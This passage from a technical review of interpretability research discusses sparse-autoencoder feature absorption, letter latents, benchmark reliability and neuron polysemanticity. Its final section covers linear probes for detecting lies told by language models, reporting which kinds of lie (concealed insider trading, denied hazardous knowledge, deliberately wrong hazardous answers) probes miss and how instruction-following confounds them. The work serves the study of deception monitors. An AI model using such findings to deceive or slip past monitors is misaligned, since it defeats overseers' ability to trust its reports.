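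Precision and recall alone can't distinguish absorption from narrowness, because in both cases the latent fires only within the labelled set. The two differ in which words the latent misses. The verb neuron in the largest Pythia model missed a group that already has a name, passive verbs, among others. Latent 6510 would need a label like "starts with S, except for words that have a latent of their own". Those exceptions depend on the SAE as well as on the words, so they should change if someone trains a wider SAE on the same activations. A gap that reflects a real subclass in the language model is more likely to persist.

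To show absorption, a researcher has to connect the silent latent with the one that replaces it, and checking which latents are active together isn't enough. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) studied the usual test for whether one latent is the parent of another, which checks whether the parent is active whenever the child is. One latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", passed as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. Another latent had no clear meaning but passed as the parent of many others because it was active on 20% of all tokens.

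Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' decoder directions to align with the direction of the child's concept, as measured by a separate probe. The political latent fails this test when treated as a child of the time latent. Similarly, the evidence about "short" is convincing because it includes latent 1085's direction as well as its firing.

### How much of the missing recall absorption explains

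Chanin and colleagues turned the analysis of "short" into a metric:

1. Find the letter's main latents, including any that result from splitting.
2. Collect the tokens that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. Estimate how much ablating each latent on those tokens would hurt the model's spelling.
4. Count a token as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

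The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the dense probe classifies correctly. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Qwen and Llama models.

The absorption rate is a fraction of all the tokens that the probe gets right. If a latent misses 30% of those tokens and the absorption rate is 3%, only a tenth of the misses are counted as absorption. Some of the rest may also be absorption, because the metric deliberately excludes cases where absorption is spread across several latents or the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter information from the word to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the word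 has little effect.

Other misses seem to occur because the SAE has no latent for the letter. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on concepts as overlapping sets was used earlier, repeated the letter test on their own SAEs, allowing each letter up to 11 main latents. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, these latents together fired on only 9% to 70% of the letter's tokens, and no other latent had absorbed the tokens they missed. In an SAE with no latent for the letter, a probe would still pick the best available one. That latent would have high precision and low recall if it happened to fire on some group of words starting with the letter.

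### Two metrics that can disagree

Ablation is slow and fails in late layers, so the standard benchmark suite, SAEBench, uses a cheaper version of the metric. It asks what share of the probe's direction comes from each latent:

share = (contribution of the latent · d) / (a · d)

Here d is the probe's direction, a is the original activation, and the latent's contribution is its activation times its decoder direction. Suppose a · d is 10, and a "short" latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has an activation of 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe. Its contribution along d is 50 × 0.12 = 6, so its share is 0.6, which is above the minimum of 0.4 that *AbsTopK* (2025) gives for absorption. SAEBench also reports a fractional score, which *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes as the contribution of other latents when the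 main ones supply less than the full amount. This score can detect partial absorption, which the original metric ignores.

The share-based version takes less compute, but it shows only that a latent contains the concept's direction, not that the model uses it. Jakub Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, compared the two versions on a new label, whether a word is capitalised. The share-based version found a single dominant latent on 12% of the tokens tested, compared with 3% for a random direction. The ablation version found none in 727 tokens on Gemma-2-2B and 273 on Gemma-2-9B. The larger model was 91% accurate at the task, and the ablation version did detect absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither a weak model nor a broken test explains this result.

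Dvořák concludes that the share-based version appears to overestimate absorption, perhaps because the SAE spreads capitalisation across several latents. That seems plausible, but the ablation version would also give zero if several latents had absorbed the concept together, because it only counts cases where one latent dominates. The result comes from one property and one family of SAEs, and the 12% is only modestly above the random baseline. It is good evidence that a metric tested only on spelling may behave differently on other properties, but it is less useful for deciding which version is right.

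Researchers also use "absorption" for different things. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to an SAE that represents apples, bananas and pears with one shared "fruit" latent. They compare the costs when k of these children are present at once. Let α be the size of what distinguishes each child from the parent, and λ the cost of one active latent. Separate latents reconstruct the input exactly and cost λk. A single parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

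λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

Results on artificial data closely matched this boundary, but the boundary doesn't apply to the spelling case. A token is one word, so k is 1, and a single parent latent saves nothing and still adds error. The errors also go in opposite directions. For the label "apple", a shared fruit latent has high recall and low precision, so it looks broad, whereas a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short" has high precision and reduced recall. A report that an SAE has "high absorption" is therefore ambiguous unless it states which of these errors the metric counts.

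### Latents scored against known features

With a real model, a low score could always mean that the human label differs from the model's own feature. *SynthSAEBench* rules this out because its features are known. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 form trees in which a child feature can occur only with its parent, so absorption can occur. The SAEs have 4,096 latents because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

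Even here, the best design reached an average F1 of only about 0.88. Raising L0 from 15 to 45 increased recall and reduced precision, as it did for the first letters. The trade-off can therefore occur even when the labels are correct and the concepts are unambiguous.

Dense probes trained on the same data averaged an F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97. Some of their advantage comes from the scoring, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold to maximise F1 but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The probes were also trained on the correct labels, while the SAEs were trained without them. A fairer comparison would tune the latents' thresholds too, which could remove many weak false positives.

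The best design was the Matryoshka SAE, which requires the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. This pushes early latents to represent general features fully, because later, more specific latents can't fill the gaps. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page also reports that Matryoshka SAEs did best on the absorption metric for real models at L0 values between 20 and 200. Absorption therefore depends on the SAE's design as well as its width and L0. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE blocks a child latent from firing unless its assigned parent fires, so the child can't replace the parent.

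### How far to trust SAE benchmarks

SAEBench tests for absorption, along with reconstruction, probing, automatic descriptions and the effects of ablating latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of SAEBench's quality metrics by rerunning them with different random seeds, tracking them during training and comparing them with known features where possible.

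Chanin recommends against using two metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). TPP tests whether ablating a concept's latents damages the probe for that concept more than probes for related concepts. SCR tests whether ablating latents can remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. At some settings, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. SCR also ranked 11 of 35 trained SAEs above an artificial one built with perfect knowledge of the features.

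The most reliable metric was a version of k-sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. The older version uses five, and with one latent, two single runs must differ by about 0.035 in accuracy for the difference to be reliable. Neither version measures how often the latent itself fires wrongly, because the probe can learn a cut-off that ignores weak, spurious firings. In the artificial tests, 16-latent probes had accuracies above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs differed considerably in how well they recovered the features.

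A high probing score may not show that training found meaningful latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed frozen at random values. On probes with five latents, the frozen versions scored only 3% to 8% lower. A combination of random directions can evidently predict many labels well, so the names given to individual latents need separate evidence.

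Chanin's audit left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one failure rather than overall quality, so the metric's reliability is less certain than its wide use suggests. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) treats absorption, SCR, TPP and reconstruction scores as jointly sufficient to show that an SAE still works after some of the language model's weights are removed. That conclusion is hard to accept because the audit found that two of the four can give a better SAE a worse score. The absorption score also covers only first letters, so a latent for another concept could start missing more of the words it should detect without changing the score.

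## Letter features that match a different concept from the label

Every absorption metric relies on a human label, such as "starts with S", to describe what a latent detects. Zhang and colleagues revisited the first-letter task and found that these labels are rarely quite right. Most of the letter latents they examined fire on a related but different set of words, so many of the latents' apparent errors come from the label.

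### Choosing a latent for each letter

The data were 168,964 tokens from Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary containing only English letters, with or without a leading space. The researchers used the same kind of spelling prompt as Chanin and colleagues and recorded the model's activations after layer 12 at the token's position. They passed these activations through 36 SAEs from SAEBench. Half were ReLU and half were Top-K, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and six levels of sparsity for each width. A dense probe on the same activations predicted the first letter with 0.958 accuracy.

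For each letter, Zhang and colleagues found every latent that fires on at least 70% of the letter's training tokens, and chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall. If no latent met that threshold, or the chosen one fired on more than half of all tokens, they counted the letter as having no latent in that SAE.

This rule favours broad latents. Suppose 1,000 tokens begin with B. One latent fires on 650 of them and on 50 other tokens, while a second fires on 800 of them and on 1,200 others. The first has an F1 of 0.76 and the second 0.53, but the first fails the rule because its recall is below 0.7. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the latent with the best F1 for each letter. They got the same latent in 63% of cases and almost the same overall result. Where the choices differed, the latent with the best F1 covered only a small part of the letter or was unrelated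 to it.

The 36 SAEs and 26 letters give 936 pairs. The latent matched the letter in just 5% of them, even though a match required precision and recall of only about 0.7 each. Top-K SAEs matched more often than ReLU SAEs (9% against 2%), and only a few letters ever matched, mainly B, H, F, G and A.

In 55% of the pairs, the latent covered the letter and many other tokens, without covering any other whole letter. Median recall in this group was 0.97, but the latent fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, so precision was roughly 0.36 (0.97 / 2.7). These latents are either broad or polysemantic, depending on their false positives.

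### What the extra tokens have in common

The latent for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Across the latents in this group, the extra tokens were typically 9.5 times as likely as other tokens to have the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues also counted directly and found that, depending on the letter, its latent fired on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter second but not first, and on only 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither place.

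They conclude that the latents detect something like "the letter near the start". If so, most of these latents are broad, because the false positives are closely related to the labelled tokens. That description is only approximate, however, since the B is the fourth letter of "getBean" and the fifth of "listBox". Both are names from computer code that join two words, and the B begins the second word. The latent might also respond to the start of any word inside a token. One way to check would be to compare "getBean" with a token such as "cupboard", where the B is also the fourth letter.

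One test is to change the label to "the letter is among the first two" and check whether the same latent is still the best choice. It often is, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this is partly automatic. If few tokens have the letter in second place, adding them barely changes the label, so a latent that covers the old label will usually cover the new one too. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the direct count.

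Two-letter prefixes provide better evidence, because the same idea predicts a surprising mistake. If a latent responds to W near the start of a token, it should fire on tokens beginning with "tw", even though they start with T. In a Top-K SAE with 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40, the smallest latent that covers "tw" is the one for W. Only 6% of the tokens that activate the W latent also activate the latent for T. A researcher probing for "starts with tw" would select the W latent and could easily mistake its many other firings for polysemanticity.

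The smallest latent for the prefix "am" fires on tokens that contain M. Only 6% of those tokens begin with M, so position near the start cannot fully explain why this latent fires.

All of these results call for some caution. The researchers added the letter-position analyses after seeing their first results. They also tested single tokens after a prompt about spelling. This test shows nothing about topic or grammar, and the prompt may have made the model attend to letters more than it would in ordinary text.

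### Misses that come from the language model

Latents with a recall of 0.97 miss few words, and most of the words they miss are not English. The latent for B misses Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and the latent for M misses those beginning with "meN-", a prefix whose last sound changes with the word that follows.

A broad letter latent usually misses words that start with its letter because the language model represents the first letter of those words weakly, rather than because of absorption. This makes the letter hard for the SAE to recover from the activations it reconstructs. In this group of latents, the dense probe typically classified 97% of the letter's tokens correctly where the latent fired, but only 36% where it did not.

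Absorption was rare even among the Indonesian verbs that the probe classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues found it in 1 of 84 missed "ber-" verbs and 6 of 243 missed "meN-" verbs.

Weak encoding doesn't explain every latent's misses. The few latents that matched their letters typically missed 18% of the letter's tokens, and a dense probe still classified 81% of those correctly. When the probe succeeds on a token the latent missed, either another latent carries the information or the SAE has lost it. A miss provides little evidence about the SAE if the probe also fails on that token.

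Across all the SAEs, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that the letter latents missed. The share was much higher, between 50% and 71%, in the wider Top-K SAEs with an L0 of 80 or less, where the researchers chose the main latents by their direction, as in the original absorption study.

Low recall is a poor measure of absorption. Across the SAEs, the correlation between the overall miss rate and the absorption rate was only 0.15. Counting only the misses on which another latent associated with the letter was active raised the correlation to 0.95.

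### Latents 3477 and 2108

For S, the selection rule picks latent 3477 in the same 4,000-latent SAE. Its precision is 0.76 and its recall is 0.77. It misses 682 of the roughly 3,000 test tokens that begin with S and fires on about 700 that do not. It fires almost exactly as often as the label occurs, so the scores don't indicate that it is broader or narrower than the label.

Other latents absorb 486 of the 682 misses, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. It fires on tokens such as "stal", "stasis" and "STOR", where latent 3477 has zero activation.

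So far this looks like the case of "short". But only 56% of the tokens that activate latent 2108 begin with S. The others have "st" somewhere else, as in "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController". Latent 2108 therefore detects "st" anywhere in a token, while latent 3477 detects something like S near the start. A few examples show how these two concepts relate to the label (the table shows which description fits each word, not measured activations):

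| Word | Starts with S | S near the start | Contains "st" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sun | yes | yes | no |
| stasis | yes | yes | yes |
| usual | no | yes | no |
| breakfast | no | no | yes |

"S near the start" and "contains st" both cover words like "stasis", but each also covers words that the other does not, so neither is a special case of the other.

If a researcher labels latent 2108 "starts with S", it misses "sun" and fires on "breakfast", so it is neither broader nor narrower than the label. It is not polysemantic either, because one simple concept, "contains st", covers its firings. Like the earlier unit for sharp objects, it detects a coherent concept that only partly overlaps with the label.

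Latent 3477 is harder to label. Widening its label to "S near the start" would turn many of its false positives into true positives, but the latent would still fail to fire on words like "stasis". To account for those misses, the label would need an exception for words on which latent 2108 fires instead, and that exception is specific to this SAE rather than a feature of English spelling.

### Parents and children, or overlapping concepts

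Zhang and colleagues argue that absorption in real SAEs is mostly an overlap between two concepts, like the one between latents 3477 and 2108. The usual account of absorption, in which a child concept lies wholly inside its parent, doesn't fit this pair.

Of 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs, none had at least 70% of its firings on tokens that also activated the parent latent, which was the study's standard for one latent lying inside another. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the absorbing latents' concepts being special cases of the letter. An absorbing latent fires on words where the parent does not, so its firings will often fall outside the parent's even when its concept is a special case of the letter. For example, a latent that fired only on variants of "short" would fail the test if absorption were complete.

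The stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens that activate these latents don't begin with the letter. This comparison uses the label, which doesn't change when a latent stops activating. Many absorbing latents respond to a word and its translations. One responds to "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor", so it may replace the L latent on the first two words, but the other two begin with A.

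The earlier calculation of why the penalty on activity favours absorption can be extended to cover this. Keep the same symbols, but let c be a feature that can also occur without the parent feature p. Suppose that both occur together on a share u of inputs and that c occurs alone on a share v. With both present, absorption saves activity worth λδ. When c occurs alone, its latent still adds δp to the reconstruction, where it does not belong, which costs a squared error of δ². The change in the average loss is therefore

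vδ² − λuδ

If v is zero, c is a true child, and the loss keeps falling until absorption is complete. Otherwise the best amount of absorption is

δ = λu / (2v)

or 1 if that is smaller. With u equal to v and a λ of 0.1, δ is only 0.05. The penalty still favours a little absorption between overlapping concepts, but the parent latent should continue to fire at almost full strength.

A sparsity penalty can't explain why latent 3477 doesn't fire at all on the absorbed words, because the latent belongs to a Top-K SAE. This type of SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps the K strongest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero. Zhang and colleagues examined tokens on which a more specific latent fired and its parent did not. With K at 20, the parent's value before this selection was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. A positive value would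 count as firing in a ReLU SAE, but the Top-K SAE set it to zero because other latents were stronger.

The parent latent rarely came close to being selected on these tokens. In SAEs with K at 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900. These ranks do not show that a researcher could recover the missing words by reading the values before selection. They compare the parent with other latents on the same tokens, but a detector for S would need higher values on S words than on other words.

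The competition for places may help explain why absorption was much more common in Top-K SAEs than in ReLU SAEs. Of the letter tokens that the probe classified correctly, Zhang and colleagues counted 22% to 32% as absorbed in Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40. No ReLU SAE exceeded 7.8%. Another comparison suggests that the share-based test they used may count too many tokens as absorbed, so the difference between the designs is more reliable than the exact rates.

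Absorption is also replaced by other patterns as SAEs become less sparse. The table compares the main latent for each letter, chosen by its direction, across three Top-K SAEs with 65,000 latents. A "specific latent" is any other latent with at least half of its firings on the letter.

| Average over the 26 letters | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the main latent fires when a specific one does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
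| Precision of the main latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Letters for which it fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 40, the specific latents often fire without the main latent. At 160, the main latent nearly always fires with them, as a parent latent should. At 640, the main latent fires on most tokens of about nine different letters. Zhang and colleagues call this polysemanticity, but a latent that responds to so much of the vocabulary may just be unselective.

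The parent-and-child account explains why training would stop a general latent from firing, and the experiments with artificial features support it directly. It also fits latents for the variants of a single word. The overlap account better explains which latents take over in these SAEs and why they fire on so many words outside the letter. Neither account explains the Indonesian verbs, where usually no other latent takes over.

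### Good scores on balanced samples

To find a better label for a latent whose label is wrong, Zhang and colleagues showed a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, 30 tokens that activate the latent and 30 that don't, and asked it for a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, they gave the model the rule without the examples and asked it which held-out tokens satisfied the rule. They compared the rules for the broad letter latents with four simple descriptions.

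| Description of the latent | Balanced held-out sample | Whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| "Contains the letter" | 0.78 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Rule written by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.73 | 0.55–0.65 |
| "Starts with the letter" | 0.56 | 0.55–0.65 |

All scores are F1. "Among the first two letters" and "among the first three letters" also scored between 0.55 and 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. The original label looks clearly worse than the alternatives on the balanced sample, but this gap mostly disappears on the whole vocabulary, where none of the five descriptions is good.

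This is the base-rate effect again, and it inflates the scores of broad descriptions most. A rule that accepts 95% of the tokens a latent fires on and 10% of all others has an F1 of 0.93 if the latent fires on half of the sample, but only 0.49 if it fires on 5% of the vocabulary. The researchers matched the two halves of the sample for length and frequency, which prevents some shortcuts but doesn't remove the base-rate effect.

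Letter latents are unusual because a researcher can score them on the whole vocabulary, which is a finite list of tokens whose spelling a computer can check. There is no such list for a concept like "deception", so a researcher would need a large random sample or the base-rate correction.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether each rule leads back to the latent it describes. They treated the tokens that the rule accepts as a new concept, chose a latent for that concept, and checked whether it was the original one. It was in 26% of cases when they chose the smallest latent that covers the concept, and in 66% when they chose the one with the best F1. The rules were the same both times, so this check tests the method of choosing latents as much as the rules.

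The letter latents' false positives clearly resemble one another, which counts against polysemanticity, but nobody has found a short description that closely matches when these latents fire.

### Whether polysemanticity depends on vocabulary

One response is that human language lacks the right words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words for the concepts that people lack. A useful new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be precise. In their demonstrations, one new word controls the length of a language model's answers and another makes the answers more varied. Both words teach the model a concept that people already have. Naming a concept that only the model has is harder, because people must first work out what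 it is.

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs, so by their definition the inputs that make a unit fire always form a concept, even if no one has a word for it. The unit looks polysemantic when the available labels divide that set into pieces that seem unrelated. A researcher whose only labels were the 26 first letters would see the W latent fire on W words and some T words, and might call it polysemantic. Adding the label "W near the start" would change that judgment, even though the latent is the same.

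Cammarata, who holds that most neurons have one main function, gives an example where the missing concept was about the model's output. A neuron that responds to the Titanic also appeared to have unrelated functions, but on inspection it was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. The automatic tool missed this because it covered only the preceding text, and better labels for that text would not have revealed what the neuron's responses had in common.

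Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a similar neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and both times it makes the model more likely to answer "John". If the neuron is labelled "about the Bible", the password question is a false positive with no visible connection to the topic, but both questions are true positives for the label "the next word is John". An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name John.

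Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, but never both at once.

### Units that still resist a single description

If every set of inputs counts as a concept, no unit is polysemantic and the word stops being useful. The unit that fires on knives, dice and poetry would have a single, unnamed concept. We need a way to tell unnamed concepts from arbitrary mixtures, and the most practical test may be whether a short description can predict which new inputs will activate the unit.

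Many latents fail this test. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a rule for 79% of a random sample of the latents in the 36 SAEs, but only 26% of the latents had a rule that passed on held-out tokens. To pass, a rule's rates of accepting the right tokens and rejecting the wrong ones had to average at least 0.75. The other latents aren't necessarily polysemantic, because the model received only 60 tokens for each latent, without their usual context, which would make a latent for a topic or a grammatical role very hard to recognise.

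The tokens that activate both latents in a pair are sometimes easier to describe than the tokens that activate either one alone. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of latents that fire together much more often than chance would predict. For 37 of the pairs, a rule described the shared tokens with an F1 above 0.7. In one pair, one latent responded to forms and translations of "add", and the other to verbs of arranging and sorting. Their shared tokens were verbs for adding, inserting, attaching or deleting, and the rule for these had an F1 of 0.94. But for six pairs the shared tokens had no pattern that anyone could describe, even though some of these latents fired together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

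In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues are optimistic about single neurons but still conclude that some are genuinely polysemantic. They agree that calling a neuron polysemantic can depend on what counts as one concept, and they avoid part of this problem by grouping a neuron's firings according to what causes them and how later parts of the network use them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either one such group or one that mattered far more than the rest.

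Their descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when tested against random text. The letter latents are a reason to be careful with that figure. A balanced sample of tokens made "contains the letter" look like a good name for them, and random passages likewise rarely contain the near misses that would show a description to be slightly wrong. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related point about the choice of texts and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

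The selection of inputs can also make neurons look more specific. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the effect came from the sorting. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, and warns that the result may differ there. A separate labelling study, meant to test Cammarata's 90% estimate, was still to come in late November 2026.

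## A deception probe whose errors may come from its training data

A dense linear probe combines all the activations in a layer into one number for each input, so its direction defines a unit, as a neuron or an SAE latent does. But neurons and SAE latents exist before anyone labels them, while a researcher fits the probe's direction to labelled examples. If the probe fires on too many inputs or too few, the cause may be those examples rather than the network.

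Deception probes illustrate the problem well because researchers have tested them on many kinds of lie. Most of these studies define a lie as a statement that a model makes but believes to be false. They infer the model's beliefs from what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

### How the probe learns what counts as deceptive

The best-known example comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers presented simple true facts as replies by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. They left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe never saw how the sentence ended. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio,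 2026) reuses this design on a smaller Llama model and gives the example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as".

The words are therefore the same in both classes, and only the activations differ, because they carry information from the instruction. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the two sets of activations. To test a new reply, the researchers average the probe's score over the reply's tokens and compare the average with a threshold.

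Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%. With the corrected recall, the base-rate formula would give a precision of about 0.42 if 1% of replies were deceptive. Such low precision would suggest a broad or polysemantic unit, even though the probe flags only 1% of honest replies.

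### What a 1% false positive rate leaves open

A threshold of this kind controls false positives only on the data used to set it. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. Its threshold flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the honest and deceptive instructions and read it at layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B, the middle of the model. Across five of the benchmark's datasets, it caught an average of 28% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest replies. Another direction they built, with a threshold set the same way, flagged 23% of the honest replies.

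Recall can also change sharply with the permitted false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a probe for falsification by AI agents, using the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes records of another model's work. The probe has an AUROC of 0.979. It catches 56.8% of the positive cases if the threshold allows false positives on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% if it allows 1%, so the same direction looks much narrower at the stricter threshold.

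Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, instead used a fixed probability cutoff of 0.5. They trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on truthful and dishonest replies from a dataset called DolusChat. At the earlier of two layers, one probe had a recall of 0.96 on deliberately wrong answers to hazardous questions, but its AUROC was only 0.64. The AUROC must be at least 0.96 × (1 − F), where F is the false positive rate, so F must be at least about a third. The probe's recall was high partly because it also flagged many honest answers.

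### Whole types of lie that the probe misses

The table compares the published *Liars' Bench* probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, with Al Zami and colleagues' version at layer 40. Both use the same type of training contrast. The numbers are AUROCs, each measured within one dataset.

| Kind of lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model itself | 1.00 | 0.97 |
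| Stating falsehoods when encouraged to | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Choosing wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |

At layer 20, the probe seems to detect a narrow kind of deception that excludes denials of knowledge. At layer 40, it ranks those denials well but fails on insider trading. The language model and the type of training contrast are the same at both layers, so neither pattern establishes the boundary of the model's own concept of deception.

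Despite the 0.94 in the last row, the probe flags none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which was set on Alpaca. All of the lies score below that threshold, but the probe's direction still separates most of them from the honest replies in the same dataset by giving them higher scores.

The activations usually contain the relevant information even when a probe makes misses like these. Moustafa and colleagues' probe scored only 0.14 on denied knowledge in Mistral, but a probe trained on half of that dataset, using activations from a follow-up question, scored 0.94 on the other half. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of ten deception datasets, and nine of them scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset could rely on that dataset's quirks, so these scores don't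 show that it detects lying in general.

### Fiction, role-play and obedience

Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original instructions. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, as well as a truthful answer that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Levy (2024), which found that a related classifier mainly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

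These false positives suggest that the probe detects something wider than deception, such as a departure from plain factual answers. Both instructions begin with "Pretend", so pretending alone does not separate the classes. But the honest examples include no stories, so the training data does not rule out the wider reading. As with the politician probe, the missing negatives could have shown the label to be wrong.

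The probe may also partly track whether a reply follows its instructions. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from instruction-following by asking Llama-3.3-70B for 7 + 6 in square brackets. One reply, "(13)", was correct but used the wrong brackets, and the other, "[11]", was wrong but followed the format. On a dataset of such pairs, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.17 for ranking true replies as more honest, so it usually scored the false reply that followed the format as more honest. The Boeing example may have a similar cause. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe scores true replies as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

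von Klinski and colleagues also had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. When each false reply followed the character's instructions and each true reply followed an ordinary assistant's, the same probe scored 0.86. When both followed the character's instructions, it scored 0.44. Much of its earlier success must have come from the instructions rather than the truth of the reply.

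### Retraining on a different contrast

If the breadth comes from the training examples, changing them should change the errors. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the facts only 2.5%. In a replication on Llama-3.3-70B, the pair of instructions explained 71.0%.

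One of their hardest datasets contains lies that a model tells under pressure about facts it knows. Training with the original instructions gave an AUROC of 0.37, and training with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.70. The researchers picked the best instructions after seeing the results, which inflates the gain. When they instead chose a probe using half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it ranked first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The training contrast therefore matters, but changing it also changes the probe's direction, as changing the class weights can for a probe on several units.

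Adding more kinds of lie to the training data does not always improve a probe. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three. The mixture was not the best for any test dataset. Training on omissions worked best for denied knowledge, which suggests that the kind of lie in the training data partly determines which lies a probe misses.

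Good results on new topics are weak evidence that a probe has learned the right concept. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie came after the same "fiction game" instructions, while the honest answers came after short, direct questions, so the probe might have detected the instructions rather than the lying.

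### Examples that separate competing labels

A more informative change is to add examples that distinguish between the possible explanations. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on true and false statements, along with questions whose instructions demanded the wrong answer. They labelled every answer by whether it was factually correct, so the probe could not rely on obedience to identify true answers. The new probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test, while a very similar probe trained without these questions scored 0.105. The new probe also scored 0.976 when true and false replies both followed a character's instructions.

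The model was the same, so its activations must already have distinguished truth from obedience. The researchers designed the training data to remove this confusion, so the result on the characters is more convincing than the perfect score on the bracket test. On Gemma 4 31B, a different probe passed the tests for obedience and two other confusions but scored only 0.17 on the characters, so there are probably other confusions that nobody has identified.

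Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows the problem in its simplest form. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so its two AUROCs must satisfy

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit

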